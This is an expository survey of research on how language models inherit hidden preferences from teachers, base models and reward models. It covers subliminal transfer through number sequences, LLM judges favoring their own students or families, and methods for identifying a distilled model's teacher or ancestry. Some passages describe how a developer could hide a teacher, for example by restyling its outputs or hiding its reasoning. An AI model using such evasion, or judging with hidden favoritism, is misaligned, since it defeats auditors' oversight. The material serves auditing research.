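If the reward models inherited these preferences, their base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern, including the reversal when asked for the worst thing, both before and after chat training, so the difference began in pretraining.

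They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model π₁. The ideal result of such training is a model π₂ with

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r(x,y) is the reward for that answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

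r(x,y) = β · log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x).

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. The *implicit reward* is the one that would have turned the first model into the second, and a researcher can compute it even for two models that share no training.

The formula gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. If a token's probability is one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other, the log ratio is 6.9. For a word that goes from 10% to 40%, it is only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

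score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The common word now scores 0.35 and the junk token almost nothing.

They tested this score by training Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the test used the same chat format as the training, all ten words ranked at the top of the list. This was an easy test, because the training questions closely resembled the test questions. An auditor could use the same score to compare a student with its control.

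For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom" (0.50). "Love" (−0.39) came second to last of 85,517 tokens, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 chat model, from 1 to 70 billion weights, so model size can't fully explain the difference. The gap mostly grew with model size. Some of that growth may occur only because the score is weighted by probability and larger models put more of their probability on one answer.

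### The same preference data on different bases

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. If the pairs alone determined a reward model's values, the two would produce similar rankings.

With about 77,000 training pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Training moved both models toward the middle. The Gemma model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

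The researchers also used a second collection of data that didn't overlap with Skywork, and got similar results. They varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

That number doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap to the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

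The threshold may also depend on the training method. Christian and colleagues used LoRA adapters throughout, and full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's values with the same data. They also fixed the random seeds, so their runs don't show how much the final gap varies by chance.

### Separating the teacher from the base

Varying the base while holding the data fixed, and the data while holding the base fixed, is called a *crossed design*. The same design can separate a teacher's influence from that of the student's base model. In this invented example, the researcher trains four students and counts how often each picks the train over the plane:

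| | Data from a train-loving teacher | Data from a neutral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60% | 40% |
| Base B | 35% | 15% |

Changing the teacher shifts the result by 20 points with either base, and changing the base shifts it by 25 points with either teacher. An auditor who had only the 60% student and the 15% student would see a 45-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from the teacher and how much from the base.

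Comparing the four students can also show whether the teacher's effect depends on the student's base. If both base B students had picked the train 15% of the time, the teacher would matter only for base A. That would suggest a signal that transfers only when the teacher and student share a base, like the numbers in the owl experiment.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a "90% survival rate" more favorably than a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same data. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping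 0.014.

The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, though even models with the same base clustered only loosely. The result also depends on which bases and datasets the researchers compared. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data. The researchers chose this pair because the original fine-tuned models had shown opposite tendencies on some biases, but both datasets are general collections of instructions and answers. Two teachers with deliberately opposed preferences could produce a much larger effect, as Tang and Yen's teachers did through correct answers to science questions.

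A base model's effect may itself come from a teacher. If the developer pretrained base A on text from an older model, the crossed design would still attribute the 25 points to the base. Measuring how much the older model contributed would require another base pretrained without its text.

### Whether scores alone can change a student

Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, so they did not test whether the preference for freedom or love would reach one. Other experiments, done under artificial conditions, show that a judge's scores or choices can pass on a preference.

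In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each request. A second copy, prompted to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge and determined which sequence was best and which was worst. The researchers then trained a student model on these pairs. Its preference for the judge's animal rose relative to a control student, and fell when the researchers swapped "best" and "worst". The effect was weakest for pandas.

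Before their judge chose a sequence, the researchers subtracted the scores the same model gave without the animal prompt, which left mainly the effect of the preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that this subtraction removes 96–99.6% of the judges' effect in their own set-up, so a preference is much harder to pick out from an ordinary judge's scores.

Kim and Choi used the full scores instead. Their students, two models with one to two billion weights, wrote invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's own base model with a favorite animal, and the reward for each text was the probability the judge gave it. They paired each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, 17 showed clear transfer toward the judge's favorite animal.

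The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the clear cases, the student's choice of animals hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

A reward model that scores ordinary answers could have a larger effect, and a shared base should matter less, because the student can learn directly from higher scores for answers about freedom. A crossed experiment could test this by training copies of one chatbot with either a Llama-based or a Gemma-based reward model, both trained on the same preference pairs.

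### Judges that favor their own students

A language model used as a judge may also give higher marks to students that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*, in a paper of that name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

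Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge, and let A_i be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for two teachers is

½ · [(W(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j) / A_j].

On one benchmark, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and in 36.8% when Gemini judged. The average is 45.95%, and the win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 19.9% higher than that. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, and the win rate with Gemini as judge is 16.9% above the average of those two. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference in win rate between the judges, which is 18.3 points here.

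Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, same instructions reused | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, new instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
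| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new Mistral student. The judge favored this second-generation student almost as much as one trained directly on the judge's answers. The score in the last row may be low partly because the judges were older and weaker.

All five averages come from GPT and Gemini models with Mistral students. Across other pairs of judges and other students, the average score ranged from −3.5% to 35.4%, and it was near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Rewording the judge's prompt moved one benchmark's score from 28.7% to 38.7%, so the small differences between the first three rows mean little.

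Much of the judges' preference was for style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A high score is therefore evidence that a student inherited something from its teacher, but not that it inherited the teacher's values.

### Judges and answers from the same family

Judges can favor related models even without distillation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families. Every judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers.

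Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly reflect answer quality. That comparison gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

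Judges likely favor their own family's answers partly because those answers are more familiar. They gave each token in those answers about twice the probability that they gave tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference to a statistical model of the verdicts, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the favoritism, because adding a variable to this kind of model can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

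The true favoritism may also be larger than these figures, because 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was reversed. Awuni and colleagues counted each flipped pair as a tie, which removes the effect of order but hides any family preference in those pairs.

An auditor therefore can't conclude that a student learned from a GPT model just because a GPT judge favors it. Li and colleagues could draw that conclusion because their students shared a base model and differed only in which model generated their training data.

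## Identifying the teacher of the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

To compare a student with its teacher, an auditor has to know which model the teacher was, and developers often don't disclose it. Several research groups have tried to identify the teacher from the student itself. The distilled models of DeepSeek-R1 are a good test of these methods because their teacher is known. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. It also released six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, and disclosed that it had trained them on R1's answers. A method for identifying teachers should identify R1 as the teacher of all six.

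### Scoring the candidate teachers

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a list of candidate teachers and measure whose writing the student has become better at predicting. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect public questions. The auditor rarely knows the questions used in training, so these are a substitute.
2. Have every candidate answer them, and keep the first 2,048 tokens of each answer.
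3. Measure how well the student predicts each answer.
4. Measure how well a reference model predicts the same answers. The reference is an earlier version of the student, ideally from just before distillation.
5. Choose the candidate whose answers show the largest improvement from the reference to the student.

The measure of prediction is the loss ℓ, which is the average of −log(probability) over an answer's tokens, so a lower loss is better. A candidate's score is

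score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student),

averaged over all the questions. In an invented example with two candidates, the losses might be:

| | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by candidate A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Answers by candidate B | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The student predicts A's answers better than B's, but so does the reference, so A's answers are probably just easier to predict. Training helped the student much more with B's answers, so B is the likelier teacher. A score of 0.50 means that the student typically gives each token about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the probability that the reference gives it.

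Subtracting the reference's loss serves the same purpose as subtracting the base model in the four-model comparison. This test has no control student, but the other candidate teachers partly replace one. If training had only made the student better at long mathematical answers in general, the scores of all candidates that write such answers would rise together.

The auditor needs token probabilities from the student and the reference model, but only text from the candidate teachers, so the candidates can include commercial models such as Claude.

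### Nineteen students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on students they had trained themselves. They made one student for each combination of four small base models, three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B) and two collections of mostly mathematical questions. Each of the 24 students was trained on about 1,000 examples. The researchers kept the 19 whose math scores had improved. The candidate teachers also included Gemma-3-27B, which was not used to train any of the students.

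The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, even though the auditor's questions came from the collection that each student had not trained on. It was also right for all 19 with programming questions. Without the reference, the student's loss identified the teacher for only 2 of the 7 Llama-taught students and none of the other 12, which is worse than guessing.

The teacher could be identified very early in training. The researchers saved one student, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, after every 16 examples. At the first save, the student had not changed because the learning rate starts near zero. At the second, after 32 examples, the method identified the right teacher in all three cases. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, by contrast, students often needed tens of thousands of number sequences before a test could distinguish the teacher's favorite animal from the alternatives.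 A pilot run can therefore identify the teacher and still be far too small to show what the student will inherit.

The choice of reference matters because the score includes everything that changed between the reference and the student. For students built on a chat version of Llama and taught by GPT-OSS-120B, an older chat version of Llama worked as well as the model they were trained from. Using a Llama model without chat training as the reference gave 0% accuracy, presumably because the score then mixed the effect of chat training with that of the teacher.

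### Seven real students and ten candidates

The real test used DeepSeek's six distilled models and s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's answers. The ten candidate teachers were R1, three Claude models, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one model each from the Gemma, Llama and QwQ families, the last being reasoning models from the developer of Qwen. R1 ranked first for all seven students on both collections of questions, while a random guess would be right one time in ten for each student.

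This is strong evidence that the method works without knowledge of the training data, but all seven students had the same teacher, and DeepSeek trained six of them. R1 was also easier to identify than most teachers would be, because it shows its full chain of thought. Llama, Gemma and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only final answers, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary of o1's reasoning.

When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's chain of thought and scored only its final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. An auditor would have named the wrong teacher every time, which is worse than an inconclusive result. For a typical question from one collection, R1 wrote about 3,600 words, of which 225 were the final answer. The method keeps only the first 2,048 tokens, so with the chain of thought included, nearly all the text it scored was reasoning.

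Final answers alone can be enough for the method to work. The Llama teacher in the controlled runs wrote nothing else, and the method identified all its students. The method seems to have trouble when a student has learned from reasoning that the auditor can't see. This seriously limits its use on commercial reasoning models, since their developers often hide the reasoning.

### Customized instructions

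A developer can also disguise the teacher by telling it how to write. To test this, Rawat and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer in a format that changes its usual style, then trained four students on those answers. The auditor, who didn't know about the format, collected Llama's answers in its normal style. The method then identified Llama as the teacher of only two of the four students.

To fix this, the auditor makes the candidates write more like the student. The auditor asks the student a few questions, puts the questions and the student's answers at the start of each candidate's prompt, and then collects the candidates' answers as before. This raised the number of correct identifications from two to three. It failed for the student built on Gemma-3-4B, whose true teacher still didn't stand out clearly from the other candidates.

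One extra success among four students is weak evidence for the repair. The share of comparisons that the true teacher won, a finer measure, rose only from 65.9% to 67.1%. Rawat and colleagues also scored each model with two decision rules and reported the one that did better, but an auditor who doesn't know the true teacher can't choose the rule that way.

They leave open what happens if one model writes the training data and another rewrites it. The score might identify either model or neither. Tang and Yen found that both the original teacher and the paraphrasing model affected their students' harm avoidance, so naming only one would leave out part of the cause.

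### When the true teacher isn't on the list

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate always produces a name, even if the real teacher is not among the candidates. To allow the answer "none of these", Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest average scores. They name a teacher only if, on both collections of questions, the same candidate comes first and the gap is significantly larger than a threshold. They set the threshold using students whose teachers are known.

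They tested the rule on each of the 19 students twice, once with the full list of candidate teachers and once with the true teacher removed, so that any teacher named in the second test was wrong. They also compared two ways of setting the threshold, one that used other students of the same teacher and one that used only students of other teachers.

| True teacher | Students | Teacher named when listed | False accusations, threshold from the same teacher's students | False accusations, threshold from other teachers' students |
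|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Llama had the top score for all seven of its students, but usually by too small a gap to identify it as their teacher. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B, which show their reasoning, produced much larger gaps. A threshold low enough to identify Llama was too low for GPT-OSS's students, so removing GPT-OSS from the list of candidate teachers led to four false accusations. This is a problem for auditors, because they are least likely to have calibrated the threshold for the teacher they least suspect.

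The rule identified R1 as the teacher of six of the seven models R1 had taught, missing only s1.1-32B. The thresholds for each model were set from the other six. When R1 was not among the candidate teachers, the rule did not identify any teacher.

A listed candidate can also score well because it is related to the true teacher. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to the final version of QwQ-32B, using its earlier preview as the reference, R1 ranked first. When they applied it to R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. If these models did learn from one another, a student of one might look like a student of another. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

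### Grammar and other habits of style

An auditor without token probabilities can still identify a teacher by its style. Rawat and colleagues found numbered headings of the form "Step 1" in all 200 Llama-3.3-70B answers they checked. Counting shared word sequences identified all seven of Llama-3.3-70B's students, but only two of Qwen3-8B's six and none of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Grammatical patterns may be a better clue. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old bridge collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five teachers. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns and trained a simple classifier to use them to identify which teacher a response came from.

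On seven datasets, the grammar-based classifier was right 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It beat a classifier based on word sequences on six of them, by 2 to 13 percentage points, and was one point less accurate on general instructions, so its advantage was often small. (Wadhwa and colleagues give slightly different accuracies in their text, but the ranking is the same.) The test assumes that the true teacher is one of the five candidates.

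In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a more reliable method on the same kind of pattern. It needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. To build a profile of each candidate, they count sequences of three to five parts of speech, average the counts over many answers, and drop the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates. They then measure how far the student's answers are from each profile.

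A raw distance can mislead, because some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model is close to them. Jang and colleagues therefore compare the student's distance from a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it:

Z = (student's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances.

The method identifies the candidate with the lowest Z as the teacher. Suppose the student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.40 from candidate B. If the other candidates are on average 0.32 from A, with a spread of 0.04, then Z for A is −0.5. If they are on average 0.60 from B, with a spread of 0.10, then Z for B is −2. The student is closer to A, but its closeness to B is much more unusual, so the method identifies B as the teacher.

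They tested this on twelve public models derived from two of DeepSeek's distilled models by further training, mostly reinforcement learning. The table shows for how many of the twelve each method identified R1 as the teacher, using two sets of math questions and two of everyday conversation.

| Method | Math: OpenMathInstruct | Math: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
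| Rawat and colleagues, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, reference from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The second row shows how easily an auditor could choose the wrong reference. The immediate parent of each of these models is one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from R1. Comparing a model with that parent removes most of R1's effect and leaves mainly the effect of the later training.

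Jang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The twelve models also share two parents and one teacher, and two of them were later trained on more R1 answers. But in a separate test on newly trained students of three other teachers, the method identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 math students and 15 of 19 conversation students. It never identified a wrong teacher when the true one was not among the candidates.

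The method does much worse when the list contains several models closely related to the teacher, such as successive releases in one product line. Further training on another model's text can also hide the earlier teacher completely. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

Punctuation can also be a fingerprint, since OpenAI's o1 uses unusually many special characters, such as typographic bullets. Rawat and colleagues scored o1's answers once as written and once with each special character replaced by its numeric code. A student that has inherited this pattern should predict the original version better than the altered one. The difference in score was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1's text, and at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1.

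R1 had a difference of 0.94, more than ten times that of models that certainly learned from o1. This may reflect the reference, a much older DeepSeek model, more than R1 itself. For GPT-OSS-120B, switching from a very old reference to a closely related one cut the difference from 0.83 to 0.32. The researchers treat this test as a clue that needs other evidence.

### Watermarked teacher text

The teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a *watermark* to the teacher's text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words chosen with a secret key. A student trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern, and the owner can then use the key to test for it.

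In effect, the owner gives the teacher a harmless preference and later checks whether a student inherited it, as Cloud and colleagues did with owls. The owner knows what to look for, which avoids much of the guesswork in the methods above. But a watermark can't help with text the model wrote before the owner added it, and an outside auditor can't add one afterwards. Rawat and colleagues also cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

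### Tests of descent through weights

A separate group of tests checks whether one model started from another's weights. The model that supplied the weights may not be the teacher. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models started from Llama's weights, but their teacher was R1, which generated their training data.

Stemma, a method by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), looks for mistakes that two models share. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which. The researchers gave a source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders. They selected 40 questions on which it kept confidently choosing the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually did not. They then gave these questions to the suspect model and counted how often it made the same mistakes.

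The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, built on the same weights, chose the same option as Qwen2.5-7B on 39 of the 40 questions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues count as unrelated, matched it on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the two models matched it on 32 and 21, so much of the method's power comes from selecting the questions carefully.

Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if both come from the same pretrained weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. In their test set, a Mistral model trained on the output of an R1-distilled Qwen model counted as related to Mistral but not to Qwen. Among 770 pairs, their method found 87.8% of the related ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the unrelated ones.

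A 1% false positive rate can still produce many false accusations if few of the models checked are related to the source. If an auditor checks 10,000 models and 100 are related, the method would flag about 88 of those and about 99 of the 9,900 others, so slightly more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated.

The auditor needs the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a developer could escape detection by training the suspect on the public exam questions that the method uses.

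If the weights of both models are public, an auditor can compare them without asking any questions. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, summarize each weight matrix W by its *spectral energy*,

t(W) = √(sum of the squared singular values of W).

The singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared weights, so t(W) measures the overall size of the weights. Computing it for every layer gives a curve showing how it varies through the model. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their curves, averaged over several kinds of weight matrix.

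This method distinguishes three levels of relationship between models. Models of "independent origin" come from separate training runs by different developers, and pairs of them had an average similarity of 0.31. Models of the "same series" are different sizes of one release, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their pairs averaged 0.65. "Shared-base" models start from the same pretrained weights, and every such pair scored at least 0.997, above the highest same-series score of 0.930.

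The method therefore separated shared-base pairs perfectly in this test, though there were only 20 of them before the researchers added copies with slight random noise. It was less reliable at separating same-series pairs from independent ones. A random same-series pair scored higher than a random independent pair 85% of the time, but Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B scored only 0.45, while the independent pair of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored 0.62. Noise too slight to affect how well a model works also lowered the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03. Given these results, a middling score isn't enough evidence for an auditor to accuse anyone.

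A model can also have several ancestors, for example if one developer fine-tunes a model and another fine-tunes the result. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore identify a set of likely ancestors instead of just one. They compare the target's outputs with those of every candidate and test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, they add it to the set and repeat the test on the rest, stopping when the closest remaining candidate fails.

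A model counts as an ancestor if the target was derived from it, directly or through intermediate models, by fine-tuning, compression or changes to the architecture. With enough prompts, the set of candidates the method selects should contain every ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time. When 50 candidates included two ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

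The guarantee limits the risk of leaving out an ancestor that is on the list, but not the risk of including a model that is similar for another reason, such as a sibling built on the same base. The unrelated candidates in the test were picked at random, so close siblings were probably rare. Unrelated models also differ a little in how similar they are to the target, and with very many prompts those differences could produce false signs of ancestry.

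### From lineage to preference

Suppose these tests show that a student learned from R1, and that both models favor the same side in some dispute. The student could have inherited that preference from R1, but the lineage doesn't show that it did, since the two models could agree for other reasons.

Tang and Yen's results with Granite students show that identifying a model's teacher is different from detecting inherited preferences. A lineage test should identify the right teacher for students taught by either version of Mistral-Small, yet those students did not inherit the difference in harm avoidance between the two versions. Students of the Qwen teachers did inherit such a difference, but a lineage test would probably identify Qwen3-32B as the teacher of them all.

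A clear fingerprint also doesn't mean that a preference has survived, because the two can fade at different rates. R1's grammar was still recognizable in twelve models after further training. But safety training removed more than half of the difference in harm avoidance that Tang and Yen's Granite students had inherited from the Qwen teachers.

A negative result also doesn't rule out inheritance. The teacher may be missing from the list, or its reasoning may be hidden. It may also have only scored the student's answers, as in some experiments described earlier, leaving the student none of the teacher's text to imitate. Rawat et al. and Jang et al. tested only students trained on a teacher's text.

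Knowing a model's lineage is most useful for deciding what to compare next. Once an auditor knows that R1 was the teacher, they can run the same probes on R1, the student and the student's base model, all of which are public. The origin of the student's weights also matters, because a student that shares a base with its teacher is more likely to inherit a preference from unrelated data. The auditor would still need to make a control student by training the same base model on another reasoning model's answers. Rawat and colleagues note that the questions DeepSeek used are unknown, so this control could only approximate the original training.

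## Reading a trained-in preference from differences in activations

An auditor who has the weights of both a student and the model it started from can compare the two models' activations. The auditor can then look for a preference without first guessing which questions would reveal it.

### Subtracting one model from another

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token. A student has the same layers as its base model, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each place in the list still means roughly the same thing in both models. An auditor can therefore run both on the same text and subtract one list from the other. (Models with different architectures have lists that don't match up, so comparing them takes other methods.)

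Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this subtraction into a method with five steps:

1. Run the student and its base model on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the student's training.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activations from the student's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
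4. Translate each average into words.
5. Add the average to the student's activations while it answers everyday requests. This exaggerates what the training added.

Averaging mostly cancels out the differences that depend on a particular text, leaving a shift that appears in the student's activations regardless of the input.

There are two ways to translate the average difference into tokens. The *logit lens* feeds the difference directly into the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. *Patchscope* uses a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. The researchers insert the difference at the last token and record which word the model predicts next. Patchscope gave better results.

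One of the models they tested was a Qwen2.5-7B student from Cloud and colleagues' experiments, trained only on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. Its ten most probable Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the activation difference added, the student answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering "a cozy cat coffee".

### An investigator with and without the differences

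People can easily read too much into a list of words, so Minder and colleagues had an automated investigator based on GPT-5 work out what each of 33 models had learned in training. The models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and the remaining one was the cat student.

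Some investigators received the translated words and the exaggerated answers, while others received only the model's normal answers to the same 20 requests. The investigators could also send a limited number of further prompts to the student and its base model. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded their conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

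| Investigator | Further prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped far more than extra questions did. The 1% figure is puzzling because one model out of 33 would be 3%. It may count single runs instead of models. The researchers' claim of an "over 30 times" advantage on details seems to depend on the 1% figure. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the investigator, or other models as graders, made no clear difference.

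The investigator identified the cat student's preference without sending any further prompts. But this was the only one of the 33 that had acquired a preference from numbers, because the researchers knew of no other open model that had done so reliably.

For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers also tried a more distant reference model, using the base model from before chat training instead of the chatbot that the student started from. The investigator did about as well, even though the activation differences now included all of the chat training. Tests of a student's ancestry are much more sensitive to the choice of reference model, as the R1 students showed.

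Minder and colleagues had no control student, so the same words would appear if number sequences from any teacher made Qwen more inclined toward cats. Subtracting a control student's activations instead of the base model's would rule this out.

### Why the test models are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to read. When every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its errors by always favoring that theme, even on unrelated text.

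They tested this by undoing the shift. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the average difference. At each token, they changed the student's activations to

h′ = h_student + [u · (h_base − h_student)] u.

This gives the student the base model's value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. All three models tested then became worse at predicting their own training data, so the shift had helped them predict it. Two of them, based on Qwen and Llama, became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests they had overfitted to the theme. The result for a small Gemma model was unclear.

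The traces weakened when the researchers mixed web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten training documents already reduced them considerably, and when the numbers were equal, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces.

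The cat student is an extreme case of narrow training, since its data contained only numbers from a teacher with one strong preference. A commercial student learns from many kinds of data at once, so if the same method finds nothing in it, that is weak evidence that it inherited nothing.

### The teacher's prompt as a vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains why a student trained on numbers would have a readable shift toward cats in its activations. In this account, a prompt such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers.

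The researchers measured both vectors on requests for numbers, at the point where the model's reply begins:

- teacher's vector = average of (base model with the cat prompt − base model with a neutral prompt)
- student's vector = average of (student with a neutral prompt − base model with a neutral prompt)

For every trait tested, the cosine between the two (1 means the same direction) rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1.

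In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave the teacher a known vector instead of a prompt. For every vector, the cosine between it and the student's shift passed 0.5 within 1,000 steps. At 0.5, a quarter of the squared length of the shift lies along the teacher's vector (0.5² = 0.25), so most of the student's change could still be something else.

The controls' cosine of 0.1, though small, is well above what two random directions among thousands of dimensions would typically have. The excess probably comes from features that all the teachers' vectors share, since all were measured on requests for numbers. When the researchers subtracted the average vector across traits, each student's vector still closely matched its own teacher's, and most mismatched pairs had a cosine near 0. An auditor who skips that subtraction could mistake the shared features for a sign of inheritance.

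### Removing the vector

Two vectors can be aligned without either one causing the preference, so the researchers added and removed the vectors in both the teacher and the student. To remove a vector from the student, they used the same replacement as Minder and colleagues. They ran the tests with prompted teachers and with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats.

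| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the base model | Preference rises significantly | 58% of the student's preference appears |
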